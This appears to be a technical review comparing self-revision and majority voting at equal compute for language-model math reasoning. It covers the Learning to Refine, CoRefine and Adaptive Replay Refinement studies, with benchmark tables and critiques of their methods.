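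The benefit also depends on how well the model checks its own work. One round of correction lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on MATH500 from 94.8% to 91.0%. Only about 15% of the answers it rejected were wrong, so most of its corrections were to answers that were already right. The same model gained 13 points on trip planning, but some of that gain may come from repaired formatting, since the newer Gemini models sometimes returned plans that the scoring program could not read.

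### Writing a new answer from four candidates

Revision can start from several drafts. In *Learning to Refine*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have a model sample four solutions, read all four and write a fifth. Their "refinement gap" is the accuracy of the fifth solution minus that of a vote over the first four. The gap doesn't account for the extra compute used to refine, since refinement takes five calls and the vote takes four.

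Untrained models showed little benefit by this measure. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.4% both ways on five mathematics benchmarks. Models with 14 billion parameters or more tended to gain more, but even QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gained an average of only 1.15 points on the two AIME sets, an increase that one more vote could also produce.

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 184,000 examples of solving a problem directly and 184,000 of refining four candidates. QwQ-32B wrote the refined solutions. For the trained model, they also report a vote over five attempts, which can be compared with four candidates plus one refinement if the refinement counts as one attempt.

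| Benchmark | One answer | Vote over 4 | Vote over 5 | Refined from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 50.1% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 66.0% |
| AIME25 | 37.8% | 46.7% | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| AMC 2022–23 | 78.5% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| MATH500 | 90.6% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 64.4% | 68.3% | 68.8% | 71.0% |
| Average | 64.3% | 70.5% | 71.1% | 73.6% |

Counting the compute for the refining call reduces the average lead from 3.1 points to 2.5. If anything, this overcounts it. On AIME24, the refining call generated 8,878 tokens on average, compared with 13,232 for a direct solution. The model also had to read the candidates, but Wang and colleagues kept only the closing summary of each, so four candidates took fewer than 4,000 tokens. Reading and writing together used about as many tokens as one direct solution. The trained model's refinement therefore beat its own voting at equal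 compute, most clearly on the hardest problems.

The gain came mainly from cases where only a minority of the candidates were right. When just one of the four AIME24 candidates was right, refinement returned a right answer 60.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for voting. Out of 960 refinements in total, these cases gave refinement 53 more right answers than voting. Refinement gained another 16 where no candidate was right and lost about 11 where two or three were.

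Wang and colleagues emphasise that refinement can succeed when all four candidates are wrong, which no vote or best-of-n over them can do. It did so 5.9% of the time on AIME24. But a fresh attempt can also succeed after four failures. In their data, four attempts contained exactly one right answer in 128 cases and none in 272. The order of the attempts is arbitrary, so the right one would have come last in about a quarter of the 128. The chance that a fourth attempt succeeds after three failures is then

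$$\frac{128/4}{128/4 + 272} \approx 10.5\%.$$

After a fourth failure the chance would be somewhat lower, but probably not below 5.9%. Refinement seems to help more by selecting a good candidate that the vote would not choose than by solving a problem that every attempt got wrong.

The comparison also leaves out a model trained only to solve problems. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 examples, a model trained only on direct solutions scored 38.3% on AIME24 and 29.6% on AIME25 with a single answer. Mixed training followed by refinement scored 51.5% and 36.5%. Wang and colleagues report no vote for either model. In the fully trained model, a vote over five answers scored about 10.5 points higher than a single answer on both benchmarks. If voting added as much here, the model trained only to solve would reach about 49% on AIME24, behind refinement, and 40% on AIME25, ahead of it. Running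 the missing votes could settle this.

### A controller that decides when to retry

SETS and the trained refiner use only the text of an answer. *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoRefine, which uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens as it writes. CoRefine averages these into a sequence of 16 confidence values per solution. A small neural network then chooses whether to accept the answer, rethink it, or try a different approach. The model retries with a summary of its earlier attempts, so even a different approach is not quite a fresh attempt.

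Jin and colleagues compare CoRefine, which averages 2.7 rounds, with a vote over 512 attempts, about 190 times as many. CoRefine used 62 to 286 times fewer tokens. But 512 attempts is a wasteful baseline, since with DeepSeek-8B, a reasoning model, a vote over 20 scored higher on three of the four benchmarks. The vote over 20 was the smallest they tested on mathematics, and it still used more tokens than CoRefine in every case.

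The table gives the results for DeepSeek-8B on four competitions of 30 problems each. Each method's compute, measured in attempts, is its token count divided by the average number of tokens per attempt in the vote over 20 attempts.

| Benchmark | One answer | Vote over 20 | CoRefine | Its cost in attempts | Tree version | Its cost in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 82.0% | 90.6% | 90.0% | 4.1 | 90.6% | 5.3 |
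| AIME25 | 77.4% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 4.5 | 87.3% | 6.9 |
| BRUMO25 | 80.0% | 91.3% | 86.7% | 4.5 | 92.6% | 4.9 |
| HMMT25 | 58.0% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 8.4 | 82.7% | 8.7 |

The fair comparison for CoRefine is therefore a vote over four to eight attempts, which nobody measured. On AIME24 and AIME25, such a vote could score anywhere between the single answer and the vote over 20. On HMMT25, CoRefine does seem to beat plain voting, since it scored 8.7 points higher than a vote that used over twice as many tokens.

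Revision may have little to do with that win. Jin and colleagues also ran DeepConf, a method that uses the model's confidence to filter and weight votes. With 20 attempts, it scored 82.0% on HMMT25 without rewriting anything, though it used about twice as many tokens as CoRefine. Unlike a plain vote, both methods use the model's confidence. To isolate the effect of revision, an experiment could let the controller decide when to stop but make every retry a fresh attempt.

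The tree version samples about four answers first, then revises the ones that the controller doesn't accept, following two branches from each. It was usually more accurate than the basic loop and, with DeepSeek-8B, used slightly more tokens. The token counts reported for another model, PaCoRe-8B, are hard to reconcile. The basic loop used 10 to 14 times as many tokens as a single attempt, while the tree used only 3.1 to 3.5 times as many. A tree that starts from four samples can use so few tokens only if its solutions are much shorter than ordinary ones.

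The controller also needs training. With DeepSeek-8B, Jin and colleagues trained it on 12,060 solutions whose correctness was known, taken from 30% of the problems in the same four competitions. They say they reserved the other 70% for evaluation, but their results cover all 30 problems in each competition, so the test appears to include the training problems. This overlap may matter little, because the controller receives only 16 numbers per solution and can hardly memorise answers, and controllers trained on one competition worked almost as well on the others. Still, a test without the overlap would be easy to run.

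### Revising until the text stops changing

The most careful comparison of revision and sampling at equal compute is *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, from October 2026. The method, ARR for short, needs no training, confidence scores or verdict from the model. It revises a solution until revision no longer changes it, and then spends what is left of the budget on a new attempt:

1. The model samples four solutions to the question.
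2. It revises each one in a single call, with no separate critique. The prompt asks it to correct any errors and to reproduce the solution exactly if there are none.
3. If the new text differs from the old, the model revises again.
4. If the two match token for token, the solution's answer becomes a vote, and a fresh attempt takes its place.
5. When the budget runs out, the most common answer wins.

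The stopping rule works because the revision is deterministic. The model always takes the most probable token, and the prompt contains only the question and the current solution $y$. If a revision returns $y$ unchanged, every later revision will too, so further calls would be wasted. The solution can still be wrong at that point, since a model may fail to correct its own mistake.

Checking for a fixed point would normally take as long as writing the solution again. ARR speeds this up by treating the old solution as a guess at the new one and checking up to 32 tokens in one pass through the model. If the two texts share their first $\ell$ tokens and the new text has $|z|$ tokens, a revision takes about

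$$1 + \lceil \ell/32 \rceil + (|z| - \ell)$$

passes in a row. An unchanged solution of 512 tokens takes 17 passes instead of 513. The model still processes every token, so this saves time but almost no FLOPs.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 800 TFLOPs per question, ARR and majority voting compare as follows. (The OlympiadBench figures average fewer runs than the others.)

| Benchmark | Problems | ARR | Majority vote |
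|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| AMC23 | 40 | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| AIME24 | 30 | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 47.6% | 49.9% |
| AIME25 | 30 | 18.0% | 25.3% |

The tie on MATH500 is the best supported of the three, with a 95% interval for the difference of −1.2 to +1.3 points. The ties on AMC23 and AIME24 are much less certain because each is based on 40 problems or fewer. The size of the loss on AIME25 is also much less certain, since 7.3 points is about two problems.

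ARR does worse than voting because it collects far fewer votes, averaging 15.0 per question on MATH500 compared with 93.3 for voting. For each revision, the model reads the old solution and writes a whole new one, which takes roughly twice as much compute as a fresh attempt, and a typical solution went through two or three revisions.

Losing five sixths of the votes did little harm on MATH500 because extra votes were worth little there. In a subset of the runs, voting scored 83.2% with 200 TFLOPs and 84.0% with 800. On OlympiadBench the same increase raised voting from 46.4% to 49.9%, and on AIME25 from 19.3% to 25.3%. A tie at a budget where the voting curve is nearly flat is thus weaker evidence for revision than it looks. (AIME24 doesn't fit this pattern, since voting gained six points there and ARR still tied.)

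ARR scored 84.6% on MATH500 with new attempts and 81.5% without them. The version without new attempts stops once its four solutions have settled, and it used only 381 of the 800 TFLOPs. The 3.1-point difference therefore shows the value of using the rest of the compute budget, not that new attempts beat revision at equal compute. A better comparison for revision alone is a vote with 400 TFLOPs, which scored 83.2%, or 1.7 points more, with slightly more compute.

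Revision did fix real mistakes. One MATH500 problem asks what kind of curve the equation $(x/2 - 3)^2 + y^2 = 10$ describes. It is an ellipse, but many attempts answered "circle", which won the vote by 34 to 27. In ARR, one solution still answered "circle" after two revisions, even though the second revision derived $(x-6)^2 + 4y^2 = 40$ and identified an ellipse. The third revision corrected the answer, the fourth changed nothing, and "ellipse" won the final vote by 13 to 5. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the method, but it shows how revision can overturn a common error that more votes would only confirm.

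Over all MATH500 runs, ARR's revisions made 663 wrong answers right and 357 right answers wrong. Revision raised the accuracy of individual solutions by only 0.5 to 2.4 points. Stopping revision earlier sometimes worked better. When ARR replaced a solution with a fresh attempt as soon as a revision left the final answer unchanged, even if the wording had changed, accuracy on OlympiadBench rose by 2.2 points (interval 0.3 to 4.2) to 49.9%, level with voting. This rule led to about twice as many fresh attempts.

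Adding a written critique didn't help either. The researchers adapted SETS so that the model criticised a solution before correcting it, and used ARR's rule for starting new attempts. On MATH500, this version scored 1.5 points lower than ARR at equal FLOPs. It corrected 244 wrong answers and made 258 correct answers wrong. Another version kept sampling revisions of the same four solutions without starting new attempts, and its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew.

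### When time is the limit

At equal FLOPs, ARR answers faster than voting because it needs fewer sequential passes. On a subset of MATH500, with half the full budget and one A100 GPU, ARR took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for voting, and both scored 90.0%.

This advantage depends on how many attempts can run in parallel. No attempt could exceed 1,536 tokens, so voting would finish within about 1,536 passes if the hardware could run every attempt at once. ARR couldn't speed up as much, because a revision can't start until the previous one is finished. In the ellipse example, ARR took 7,877 passes.

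Voting can also save time by making fewer attempts. When both methods were limited to 8,000 passes on MATH500, voting matched ARR's accuracy with far fewer FLOPs. ARR therefore suits a system with little parallel hardware and a fixed FLOP budget, while voting uses fewer FLOPs when both methods have the same deadline.

### When revision deserves part of the budget

Across models and benchmarks, net repair was the best predictor of whether ARR would beat voting (correlation 0.76). Net repair is the number of answers repaired minus the number spoiled, divided by the number of revisions. On average, ARR scored 1.3 points more than voting where net repair was above 0.25%, and 8.7 points less where it was negative. Net repair measures the break-even condition for a single revision on real answers, and anyone with a few hundred labelled questions can estimate it before choosing a method.

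On the five other models, voting led by an average of 1.5 points at the largest budgets. The lead was 0.7 points without Qwen3.5-2B, whose revisions often kept only the final answer, and the two Gemma 4 settings where revision mostly repaired formatting. Voting won on LiveBench's reasoning puzzles with every model tested, by up to 20.4 points. Chen and colleagues found the opposite on those puzzles with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is probably much stronger than these models and was prompted to check each answer against the puzzle's constraints.

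All ARR experiments used models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer with their reasoning modes switched off. Widening ARR's search from four starting solutions to eight raised its accuracy by 1.9 points, to within half a point of voting. A better reviser might help more, because ARR's revisions still spoiled more than one answer for every two they repaired, and SCoRe's training reduced this kind of damage far more than it increased repairs. Nobody has yet run ARR with a model trained that way.
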